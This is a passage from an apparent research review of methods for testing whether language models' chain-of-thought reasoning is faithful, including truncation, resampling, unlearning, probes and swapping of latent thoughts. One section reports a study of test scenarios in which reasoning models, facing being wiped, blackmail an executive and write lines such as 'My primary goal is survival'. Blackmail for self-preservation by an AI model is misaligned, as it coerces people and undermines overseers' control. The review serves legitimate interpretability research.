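A flip happens only when another answer overtakes the original one. A likelihood score also picks up smaller losses of confidence. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, turn truncation into such a score. For a question $q$, steps $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the model's original answer $a$, the score for cutting the trace just before step $i$ is

$$s_i^{\text{trunc}} = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

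Suppose that in the team problem the model gives 24 a probability of 0.95 after the full chain and 0.60 after the first step alone. The model answers 24 both times, so a flip test detects no change, but the score is $\log(0.95/0.60) \approx 0.46$. A score of $s$ means that the cut divides the original answer's probability by $e^s$.

Averaged over steps, Qwen3-8B scored 3.47 (a factor of about 32) on GSM8K but only 0.15 (a factor of about 1.2) on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. Like a low flip rate, a low score is ambiguous.

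Swaroop and colleagues also replace single steps. They choose an irrelevant fact in the step's general subject area from a collection of about 350,000 and have the model rewrite it in the step's style. The model then either continues from the replacement or answers with the original later steps still in place. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 0.58 when it continued and 0.43 when the later steps stayed fixed, both far below its truncation score. One reason is that truncation also removes the final calculation, while the model can still recover after a replacement. They report that in traces scoring below 0.5 the model typically ignores or corrects the replacement, and that traces scoring above 8 are typically incoherent. A low score can therefore come from a model that processed the replacement and corrected it.

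An example from Swaroop and colleagues shows how redundancy affects the score. Qwen3-4B had to say whether playing happy hardcore at a funeral would be unusual. The question included the facts that happy hardcore is dance music, raves are upbeat and funerals are sombre. The model wrote four steps, and each scored 0.000. Swaroop and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer was fixed before the model wrote the steps. But the steps mostly restate the question, so replacing one removes no information needed for the answer.

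They then fine-tuned models on traces in which a replacement had lowered the likelihood of the original answer. After this training, each of Qwen3-4B's steps on the funeral question scored about 3, so replacing any one of them with an irrelevant sentence made the correct answer roughly 20 times less likely. This isn't obviously an improvement, because the question still contained everything needed to answer correctly.

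### Resampling a step from the model itself

Instead of writing an edit by hand, an experimenter can go back to the point just before a sentence and let the model continue from there, often with a different sentence. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations with each sentence $S_i$ in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ instead. They discarded runs in which the two sentences meant much the same, judging this by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). They then compared the final answers:

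$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the answer when $S_i$ stays, and $A'$ is the answer when the model replaces it. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. If 80% of runs answer 24 with the original sentence and 50% do when it is replaced, and all other runs answer 27, the importance is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.22$.

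Resampling and forced answering identify different sentences as important. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence, calculations shifted the answer most. When they resampled, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including decisions to backtrack, mattered most. A likely explanation is that once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will usually do the conversion even if a particular line is worded differently, whereas replacing the decision can lead it to a different approach.

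As a cross-check, they blocked all later text from attending to a given sentence, which isolates its direct effect on each sentence that follows. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling measures the total effect and blocking attention is off-distribution.

After a sentence is replaced, the model can restate its content later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly until the content stops reappearing, and defines the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. The paper then measures importance using only the runs from which the content has disappeared completely.

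Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario in which a model, working as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When they counted only runs in which the removed sentence's content did not reappear, planning sentences stood out, so the reappearing content had hidden their effect. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision, with divergences of 0.001 to 0.003. They call this only suggestive evidence that self-preservation did not drive the blackmail, because a model's internal reasons may differ from its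 text.

They also compared resampled sentences with hand-made edits. They inserted a sentence into each trace, such as an expression of doubt, an ethical concern or an alternative plan. They wrote some of these sentences by hand, copied others from elsewhere, and took the rest from the model's continuations at the insertion point. The table gives the share of insertions after which the model continued as if the sentence were not there.

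| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| The same model in another trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored its own resampled sentences least often. The difference was larger in the final decisions, where some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail while sentences from the other three sources barely changed how often the model chose it. Resampled sentences may have more effect partly because they are more relevant to the surrounding reasoning. For example, the resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan the model has just described, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere.

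On maths problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often, though a separate score of how much the text changed was slightly higher for resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on its context. So hand-made edits are not always too weak, and this problem may affect the older results on arithmetic less than results on decisions.

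Some influences are spread over so many sentences that changing any one sentence would reveal little. Macar and colleagues found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a 14-billion-parameter model more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, they took a trace in which the model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the trace's opening sentences, and let the model finish 100 times. The model chose the hinted option more often as they pasted in more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

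The main drawback of resampling is its cost. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 of them.

### Step corruption by position

A design that takes less compute corrupts each step once and measures how the effect varies along the chain. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The chains were much shorter and more regular than those of reasoning models. They used 100 examples from each of three tasks, which were Dyck-n, where the model keeps count of open brackets and names the next closing one; PrOntoQA, where it applies rules about invented creatures, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus"; and GSM8K.

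To corrupt a step, they miscount the brackets, change "every" to "no", or write that 15 × 2 = 32. They delete all later steps and measure the margin $LD$ by which the correct answer's logit (the raw score from which the model computes a probability) exceeds that of the best wrong answer. The normalized logit difference decay is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

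If corruption cuts the margin from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. At 100, the best wrong answer scores as high as the correct one, and above 100 it scores higher. A negative value means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the corruption. Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first. The table lists each model's average NLDD, followed by its horizon.

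| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 96.7, step 6 | 96.1, step 5 | 61.5, step 6 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 20.6, step 16 | 84.3, step 16 | −52.5, step 11 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 3.0, step 11 | 9.5, step 11 | 12.5, step 9 |

Ye and colleagues place the horizon at 70–85% of the chain and suggest that a developer could cut the steps after it. But their figures range more widely, from step 5 of 8 (63%) to the last step for Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, which leaves nothing to cut.

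The design also makes it hard to tell why the effect falls after the horizon. A low value at a late step may mean that the model does not use that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. High values are also ambiguous because the researchers delete everything after the corrupted step, which leaves the false statement as the last step the model reads before it answers. On GSM8K, some of the effect may come from the model copying a wrong number.

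The most surprising result is that corruption made Gemma more confident in the correct answer on PrOntoQA, where it answered 99% of the questions correctly. The average NLDD was −22.9 at the horizon and fell to −120.2 after it. A test that counted only changed answers would have missed the increase in confidence. Ye and colleagues conclude that the written steps interfere with an answer Gemma has already computed. But every corruption also shortens the chain, and the shortening may have helped Gemma regardless of the false step's effect.

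### Unlearning a step from the weights

Editing the text leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model may restore a fact that an experimenter has deleted. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, consider this a basic flaw and change the model's weights instead. They have the model write a chain, which they split into sentences. For each sentence, they retrain a separate copy of the original model to make that sentence less likely. They change only one weight matrix in each layer, a type that earlier research had linked to stored facts. The altered model then answers the question without writing out its reasoning. They count the chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer.

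The method works only if unlearning removes the step without damaging the rest of the model. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted step by 43% on average. The model still gave the same answer to 98% of held-out questions from the same dataset, and its MMLU score fell only from 63.9 to 63.8. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain changed answers. But the held-out set contained only 20 random questions, so damage to closely related facts could have gone unnoticed.

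Unlearning often changed the answers of the four models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. An answer may stay the same because of redundancy or because unlearning failed to remove the relevant knowledge, so Tutek and colleagues treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness.

Unlearning and truncation can give opposite results on the same question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that unlearning applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. On those questions, deleting the whole chain doesn't change the answer, so truncation shows no reliance on it. The chain can still count as faithful under unlearning if the model uses the same facts when it answers directly. Both results can be right, because on the looser definition a chain can be faithful even if the model doesn't rely on it.

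### Reading the answer from activations

An experimenter can also check how early the answer becomes readable inside the model, without changing the text or the weights. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At each point in a trace, they compared the probe's prediction with a forced answer and with the judgement of a monitor, a second language model that looks for an answer in the text so far.

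On MMLU questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

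They call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident but writes as if it were still deciding. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned the final answer a probability above 90% before the first step. On easy questions like this one, probes and truncation both indicate that the later text adds little.

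However, confidence does not make all of the text performative. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer never fell below 90%. Sentences in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation appeared 0.020 times per step in those traces, compared with 0.045 in the others. This fits Bogdan and colleagues' finding that expressions of doubt have high importance. But Boppana and colleagues could not establish whether such sentences come before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, because the order varied between models and datasets.

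Probes and truncation give different results on smaller models. In versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose over the trace while the accuracy of forced answers stayed flat. Someone using only truncation would conclude that the added text made no difference, even though information about the eventual answer was building up in the activations. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced-answer prompt may be the cause, because it interrupts these models in a way that doesn't match how they normally write.

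A probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Ye and colleagues could read the bracket depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, although Gemma solved none of the Dyck-n problems when it wrote out a full chain. Boppana and colleagues come closer to testing whether the remaining text matters by stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reaches a threshold. On MMLU, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. But the probe's early prediction can be wrong even when its confidence is high. On a question about Python 3, it reached 90% confidence in an answer that followed the rules of Python 2. At step 38, R1's text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

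## Swapping reasoning between questions in both formats

An experimenter can replace all of a model's reasoning, rather than a single step, by giving it the reasoning it produced for a different question. The question that supplies the reasoning is called the donor, and the one that receives it is the recipient. The swap works for both written and latent reasoning, because the experimenter can copy a latent vector from one run to another without being able to read it. For example, if the team problem receives the reasoning from a problem whose answer is 7, a model that relies on its reasoning should shift its answer from 24 towards 7.

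Two studies swapped reasoning between questions, using both written steps and continuous thoughts, and got similar results. Swapping in another question's written steps changed most answers, while swapping in its continuous thoughts changed few. Their conclusions were nearly opposite. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, call the thoughts placeholders, while Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, call them compressed, faithful and steerable encodings of reasoning steps.

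### The swap on MMLU

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on PrOntoQA, the logic task about invented creatures. They compared written reasoning of up to five steps with five continuous thoughts trained by Coconut's method. They then collected each model's reasoning on 1,000 MMLU questions and shuffled it among the questions, using the same shuffle every time.

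| Model | Accuracy with written steps, own → swapped | Answers changed | Accuracy with thoughts, own → swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

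When given the thoughts from another question, LLaMA 3 changed 179 of its 1,000 answers but got one more right than before, so the changes must have helped about as often as they hurt. If a question's own thoughts had carried information the model needed to answer it, swapping them should have hurt more often than it helped. Falcon is a partial exception, because it changed 231 answers and got 34 fewer right, a larger drop than chance would usually produce.

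The swap may not have caused all of the changed answers. The Coconut models often ignored the requested answer format, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o work out which option each output meant. Any inconsistency in GPT-4o's readings would count as a changed answer, and only in the results for latent thoughts, so the true effect of swapping thoughts could be even smaller than the table suggests. One figure for written reasoning also looks doubtful, because LLaMA 2 and the much newer Qwen 2.5 both score exactly 75.2%.

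### Changing the tone of an answer

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the models for opinions and tried to make the replies sound happy. They trained a probe to recognise tone, then shifted the models' internal representations of either the written reasoning or the latent thoughts. GPT-4o judged whether the reply had the intended tone.

| Model | Happy replies, written reasoning shifted | Happy replies, thoughts shifted |
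|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 26% → 100% | 3% → 3.75% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 31.25% → 46.75% | 22% → 17.75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% → 93.75% | 7.5% → 9.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 22% → 75.25% | 7.5% → 6.25% |

An experiment on how the models respond to harmful requests pointed in the same direction.

These results support the placeholder reading, but the comparison favours text. A written chain of several steps contains many more tokens than the five thoughts, so the experimenters had more places to apply the change. They also edited a representation only when the probe classified its tone with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the thoughts lie far from the model's ordinary word embeddings, so the probe may not have worked on them, and the experimenters may have left some thoughts unedited. Giving a cheerful opinion also requires little reasoning, so a model could answer without using its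 thoughts here and still use them for arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained LLaMA 3 with Coconut on MMLU questions after making option C correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test set, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original data. In a similar test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they added a long passage about the correct answer to each training question. The trained model scored almost 100% when the passage was about the right answer and almost 0% when it was about a wrong one.

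The continuous thoughts may not have caused this. After the first pass through the HotpotQA data, which used only written steps, the passage misled the model about 20% of the time. The rate rose to nearly 100% from the second pass, when continuous thoughts began to replace written steps. But the second pass also gave the model more training on the biased data. A fair comparison would need a model trained for just as long on only written steps.

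### The transplant and the directional figures

Chang and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them mainly on maths problems. Each version used six thoughts. They compared swapping thoughts between questions, which they call a transplant, with removing thoughts and with making small edits to the second thought. The table gives the share of answers that changed and the average change in the log-probability of the target answer.

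| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability | "Directional" figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 | |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 | |
| Rotate the second thought towards one from a similar problem | 21.5% | +0.85 | |
| Move the second thought towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 | |
| Transplant another question's thoughts | 2.5% | −0.05 | 48.3% |
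| Transplant another question's text | 95.0% | −4.51 | 30.0% |

A change of −0.05 lowers the target answer's probability by about 5%, while −4.51 divides it by about 90. Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the thoughts transfer a "reasoning plan" better than text does, because the thoughts have a higher directional figure. They do not say which model produced these results or how many questions they used.

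Neither the main text nor the appendix defines what the directional figure is a share of. The paper says only that the transplant tests whether the answer moves towards the donor's. The figure can hardly be the share of all transplants that changed the answer to the donor's, because 48.3% is far more than the 2.5% of answers that changed. If it is a share of the changed answers, the rates of transfer are

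$$0.025 \times 0.483 \approx 1.2\% \text{ for thoughts}, \qquad 0.95 \times 0.30 = 28.5\% \text{ for text}$$

On this reading, text transferred the donor's answer about 24 times as often as thoughts did. The 48.3% figure might instead count every case in which the donor's answer became even slightly more likely. Random changes would do that about half the time, so the figure would be no evidence of transfer. Neither reading supports the claim that thoughts transfer a plan better than text.

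Removing all the thoughts changed more than four times as many answers as replacing them with thoughts from another question. If the model depended on problem-specific content in the thoughts, replacing them should change at least as many answers as removing them. A more likely explanation is that the model relies on having six vectors of a familiar kind before it answers, which another question's thoughts provide. If so, Chang and colleagues' own transplant result supports the placeholder reading.

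Their case for faithful encodings also rests on comparing the thoughts with the model's internal states at the end of each written step. A linear map could predict those states from the thoughts with high similarity. When they passed the thoughts through the model's output layer, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. The thoughts therefore contain information related to the steps, but some of the similarity may reflect the question that both come from. The map also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

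### Copying a stated answer

A written chain normally ends by stating its conclusion. If an experimenter pairs that chain with a different question, the model can change its answer by copying the last line, without following any of the reasoning before it. A continuous thought has no last line to copy, so the same swap may test different things in the two formats.

The problem is especially clear in Zhang and colleagues' study. Their prompt for written reasoning told the model to finish with "Answer: X", where X is the letter of an option, and they do not say whether they removed this line before the swap. The letter from one MMLU question is unrelated to the correct answer to another, so a model that always copied it would be right about 25% of the time and would change about 75% of its answers. Falcon scored 23.7% and changed 74.9%, and LLaMA 2 scored 25.3% and changed 73.1%. These figures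 closely fit copying, but random guessing would produce the same ones.

Copying explains less of Chang and colleagues' result. If the directional figure is a share of changed answers, 70% of the answers that changed after a text transplant did not match the donor's answer. Transplanted reasoning about unrelated people and objects may simply have disrupted the model's processing. A high flip rate for text can therefore reflect a mix of copying, disruption and real use of the steps.

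Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, reduce the disruption by using a donor question, called a twin, that is almost identical to the recipient. In one question, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model must work out how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8 and the answer is 19. The authors run the model on the twin, put the twin's reasoning into the original question, and count only how often the model answers 19, which separates transfer from other changes in the answer.

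They built 824 such pairs from GSM8K and tested versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. For written reasoning, they recalculated the reference solution with the new number. They took the latent thoughts from the vectors the model produced on the twin question. Those vectors are sometimes wrong, so the table also gives the rate for pairs in which the model solved both questions without a swap.

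| Format | Answer follows the twin, all pairs | Answer follows the twin, both questions solved | Ordinary GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 97.2% | 99.9% | 59.3% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% | 36.0% |

The twin's text still ends with 16 + 3 = 19, so the model can copy the 19, and the 97.2% has the same weakness as the earlier text results. The latent results are more informative. When given the twin's thoughts, CODI produced the twin's answer in more than two thirds of the pairs it could solve, so the thoughts were not acting as mere placeholders. This is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' 2.5%, unless their figure comes from a Coconut model or larger models depend less on their thoughts.

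Ouali and colleagues also passed each thought through the model's output layer to check whether the twin's values were readable. They used only pairs in which the changed number altered an intermediate result. Coconut's thoughts showed the twin's values in 44.7% of these pairs, but its answer followed the twin in only 8.9%. Chang and colleagues could therefore be right that the thoughts encode reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues that the answer barely depends on them. CODI's thoughts showed the twin's values in 24.8% of pairs, but its answer followed the twin in 40.3%, so this method can also miss information that the model uses.

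### Whether the task needed the thoughts

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on PrOntoQA and then swapped thoughts on MMLU. That training didn't require the thoughts to help with exam questions on law or chemistry. Lanham and colleagues' results also suggest that many MMLU questions need little reasoning. Zhang and colleagues do not report their Coconut models' accuracy with the thoughts removed. If removing them barely changed accuracy, the swap shows that the models didn't need thoughts for MMLU, but it is weak evidence about tasks where they do.

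This objection is weaker against Chang and colleagues' result, because they trained and tested their models on maths, where written steps usually help. Removing every thought still left about 89% of answers unchanged. Ouali and colleagues' results suggest that how much the thoughts affect the answer depends on how much the model gained from them. A model trained to answer without reasoning scored 30.3% on GSM8K. Coconut scored only 5.7 points higher and rarely followed the twin, while CODI scored 25.3 points higher and followed it much more often.

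Swapping thoughts can have a large effect when a model does depend on them. Ouali and colleagues' own method, FLaRe, turns random noise into eight vectors that represent a compressed written solution, and the model answers from the question and those vectors. After the first stage of training, FLaRe scored 55.3% on GSM8K with its own vectors, 40.6% with no vectors and 5.9% with vectors from another question. The wrong reasoning did much more harm than no reasoning, the opposite of Chang and colleagues' result. After a second stage of training, accuracy with another question's vectors was 21.6%, so the model relied somewhat more on the question than before.

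An even smaller model gives a similar result on a task with a known intermediate value. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on chained arithmetic and swapped its internal states between problems that shared the last input but had different intermediate results. The effect also depended on which thought they swapped. Swapping the first thought changed the answer to the donor problem's in 80.1% of cases, while swapping the fifth did so in only 0.5%.

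### Steering compared with normal use

Chang and colleagues' strongest evidence against the placeholder reading is that two kinds of small edit to the second thought changed 21.5% and 24.1% of answers. The first kind rotated the second thought slightly towards the final thought of the most similar training problem. The second kind moved the thought in a direction calculated to make the correct answer more likely. On Qwen3-8B, the best step size for this edit was a fifth of the vector's length.

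Since these edits can change a quarter of the answers, the thought must have some influence on the output. But the second edit searches for the direction that changes the answer most, and the model may never use that direction by itself. Many inputs to a neural network have such directions, including inputs that carry no reasoning. A useful comparison would apply the same edit to the "pause as thought" version of Coconut, which Aswal and colleagues use as a control. If editing a pause token changed as many answers, the effect would not be specific to continuous thoughts.

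Rotating one thought towards a vector from another problem changed more than eight times as many answers as replacing all six thoughts with those from another problem. If the thoughts formed a plan that the model followed, replacing all six should have had the larger effect. Chang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They also report that their edits improve accuracy, but the gains are small. Edits to the second thought raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points on the three maths test sets. The largest gain took Qwen3-8B with Coconut from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K, using the edit that aims at the correct answer. That edit requires knowing the correct answer, so it can push the model towards it without improving the model's reasoning. If the edits also changed about a quarter of answers on these tests, most of the changes must have either replaced one wrong answer with another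 or been cancelled out by changes in the opposite direction.

### A swap without the conclusion

A better comparison would remove the conclusion from the donor text and use only questions that the model fails without reasoning. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues did this. In the example about Ann, the experimenter would first check that the model gets the original question wrong without reasoning and right with it. The donor would be the twin with its last step deleted. The experimenter would then give the model the original question and the line 8 × 2 = 16, and require an immediate answer.

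Each likely answer would point to a different source. A model that continues from the donor's reasoning adds the 3 from the question to 16 and answers 19. A model that works from the question alone answers 21, and one that copies the last number in its input answers 16. The twins must differ before the deleted step, or the remaining text would be the same for both questions.

The same pairs can test continuous thoughts, but an experimenter cannot delete a conclusion from a vector as reliably as from written text. The experimenter could use the output layer to look for the final answer in each thought and leave out the pairs where it appears. This would catch only some cases, because CODI's answers often followed the twin when the twin's values were not readable. The experimenter could also replace only the earlier thoughts and let the model compute the rest, though the first thought could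 already contain a conclusion.

Any swap could change some answers, so the experiment also needs baselines. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, describes two. One puts a question's own latent states back in, which should change nothing if the procedure is harmless. The other uses an unrelated donor to measure general disruption. The swap's effect is how much more often the donor's answer appears than when the question's own states are put back.

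The number of suitable questions would vary with the method. If the separately trained no-reasoning model is a fair guide, written reasoning lets a model solve at least 380 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions that it would otherwise fail, and CODI's thoughts let it solve at least 330. For Coconut the minimum is only about 75, so estimating its reliance precisely might require a larger set of questions.

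## Patching intermediate values in a small arithmetic model

Replacing all of a model's thoughts at once cannot show which vector carries which number. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced single vectors on problems whose intermediate values they knew. They used a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B and trained it on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). For the patching experiments, they wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. The team problem is one of these templates, filled with 3, 5 and 2.

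### One model that answers in three ways

Patching is only worth doing if the vectors help the model answer. Shen and colleagues compared CODI with a separate model that they fine-tuned on questions and answers alone. CODI scored 55.6% on GSM8K and the separate model scored 30.9%. CODI produces continuous thoughts before it answers, but it also learned from written solutions, because its teacher task trains the same weights. Those solutions could improve its answers even if it didn't use the thoughts.

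Cywinski and colleagues therefore trained one model to answer in three ways: directly, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. A marker after the question selects the mode. The modes share weights, so all three benefit from the written solutions. On GSM8K the model scored 36.72% directly, 42.10% with written steps and 41.60% with continuous thoughts, so the thoughts added only 4.88 points. They added 15.55 points on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, and nothing on CommonsenseQA.

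*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated the three-mode training and found that the thoughts slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K. The table compares the results for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Training | Direct answer | Written steps | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, Shen and colleagues | 30.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Separate models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 30.1% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
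| Three-mode model, Cywinski and colleagues | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| Three-mode model, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% |

In both three-mode models, direct answers were about six points more accurate than a separate model's, which fits the idea that written solutions help even when the model doesn't reason. But most of the thoughts' advantage disappeared because accuracy with thoughts fell sharply, by 22 points in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's own comparison. Training a model to answer directly may weaken its use of the thoughts. The three-mode baseline allows a fairer comparison on training data, but it comes from a different model than ordinary CODI.

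Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested ordinary CODI by replacing each thought with the average thought at that position. Accuracy fell from 56% to about 31%, close to the separate direct-answer model's 30.1%. So for ordinary CODI on GSM8K, the original comparison may have been less misleading than the three-mode results suggest.

### Finding the 8 and the 16

Cywinski and colleagues located the intermediate values with the logit lens, which passes an internal state through the model's output layer to show which token that state makes most likely. Their model runs six latent steps but has seven latent vectors, because the marker that opens the latent stretch also produces one. In the team problem, the 8 appeared strongly at the third vector and the 16 at the fifth. The same two positions held the intermediate values across 1,000 problems. When they ended the latent stretch early, accuracy rose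 notably after the fifth step and did not improve with the sixth.

The values were just as readable on many problems the model got wrong, so holding the right numbers did not guarantee the right answer. Readable values are also weak evidence that the model uses them, since Aswal and colleagues found them even in a model without recurrence. The final answer, 24, did not appear in any of the vectors because CODI's training leaves out the last written step. Patching these vectors therefore gives the model no stated conclusion to copy, unlike a text swap.

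### Patching in the same value or a different one

Cywinski and colleagues then overwrote one vector at a time and let the model answer. They took the replacement from one of three sources:

- an average over other problems with the same intermediate values
- an average over problems with different intermediate values
- a random vector

For the team problem, the first average could include a problem in which a team starts with 2 members and recruits 6, and each member then recruits 2 more. Its intermediate values are also 8 and 16. The second average could come from problems whose intermediate values are 9 and 18.

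At the third and fifth vectors, the same-value average left accuracy unchanged, while the different-value average lowered it notably. Neither average affected accuracy at the other positions. Even random vectors did not lower accuracy at the last two positions, which suggests that the model no longer used the vectors once it had processed the second value.

This pair of patches is stronger evidence than a flip rate because the two patches are equally artificial. Both insert an averaged vector, built from other problems, that the model never produced itself. If the artificial vector were the cause of the errors, both patches would cause them. The effect of the value is therefore

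$$\Delta_{\text{value}} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy after each patch. Suppose the model normally answers 55% of the problems correctly, and 35% after a different-value patch. If accuracy after the same-value patch is still 55%, the whole 20-point loss comes from the value. If it is also 35%, the patch has merely disrupted the model. A flip rate for the different-value patch alone could be identical in both cases.

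The pair still leaves some doubt about what the fifth vector contains. In the team template, any problem with the values 8 and 16 must also have 2 as its third number and 24 as its answer, so the vector might carry the 2, or partial information about the 24, rather than the 16.

A second experiment addresses this by testing for a particular new answer. Cywinski and colleagues averaged the fifth vector over problems that shared only their second intermediate value, then patched the average into a problem with a different one. If they patch a vector for 18 into the team problem, the model should add 18 to that problem's 8 and answer 26. The problems used to compute the average have other answers. For example, a team of 9 whose members each recruit 2 people grows to 27, and a team of 3 whose members each recruit 6 grows to 21. To reach 26, the model has to combine the patched 18 with the 8 from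 the original problem.

The model almost never gave the implied answer without a patch, but did so much more often with one, even when the average came from entirely different templates. Random vectors rarely had this effect. The transfer across templates suggests that the vector represents the number in a form that doesn't depend on the story around it.

The model still did not give the implied answer very often. Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector and the question still supported the original answer, so the model may sometimes have recomputed the 16.

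### Hiding the numbers in the question

The patches show that the answer can depend on the values in the thoughts. Cywinski and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts were enough to produce the answer when the model could not get the numbers from the question. For each template, they averaged the model's activations on the question over 50 versions with different numbers. The average preserves the structure of the problem but blurs the numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly from it.

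They then put latent vectors into this blurred run. A problem's original vectors restored accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% when the question was intact. Averaged vectors with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while those with different values didn't improve accuracy at all. Since the averaged vectors had little in common with the original problem except the intermediate values, the recovery depended mainly on those values.

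The thoughts alone recovered a little over a third of normal accuracy. The direct path probably accounts for part of the rest. Cywinski and colleagues found signs of both the intermediate results and the final answer in the model's activations on the question, before the latent thoughts began, so for some problems the model may already have had most of what it needed.

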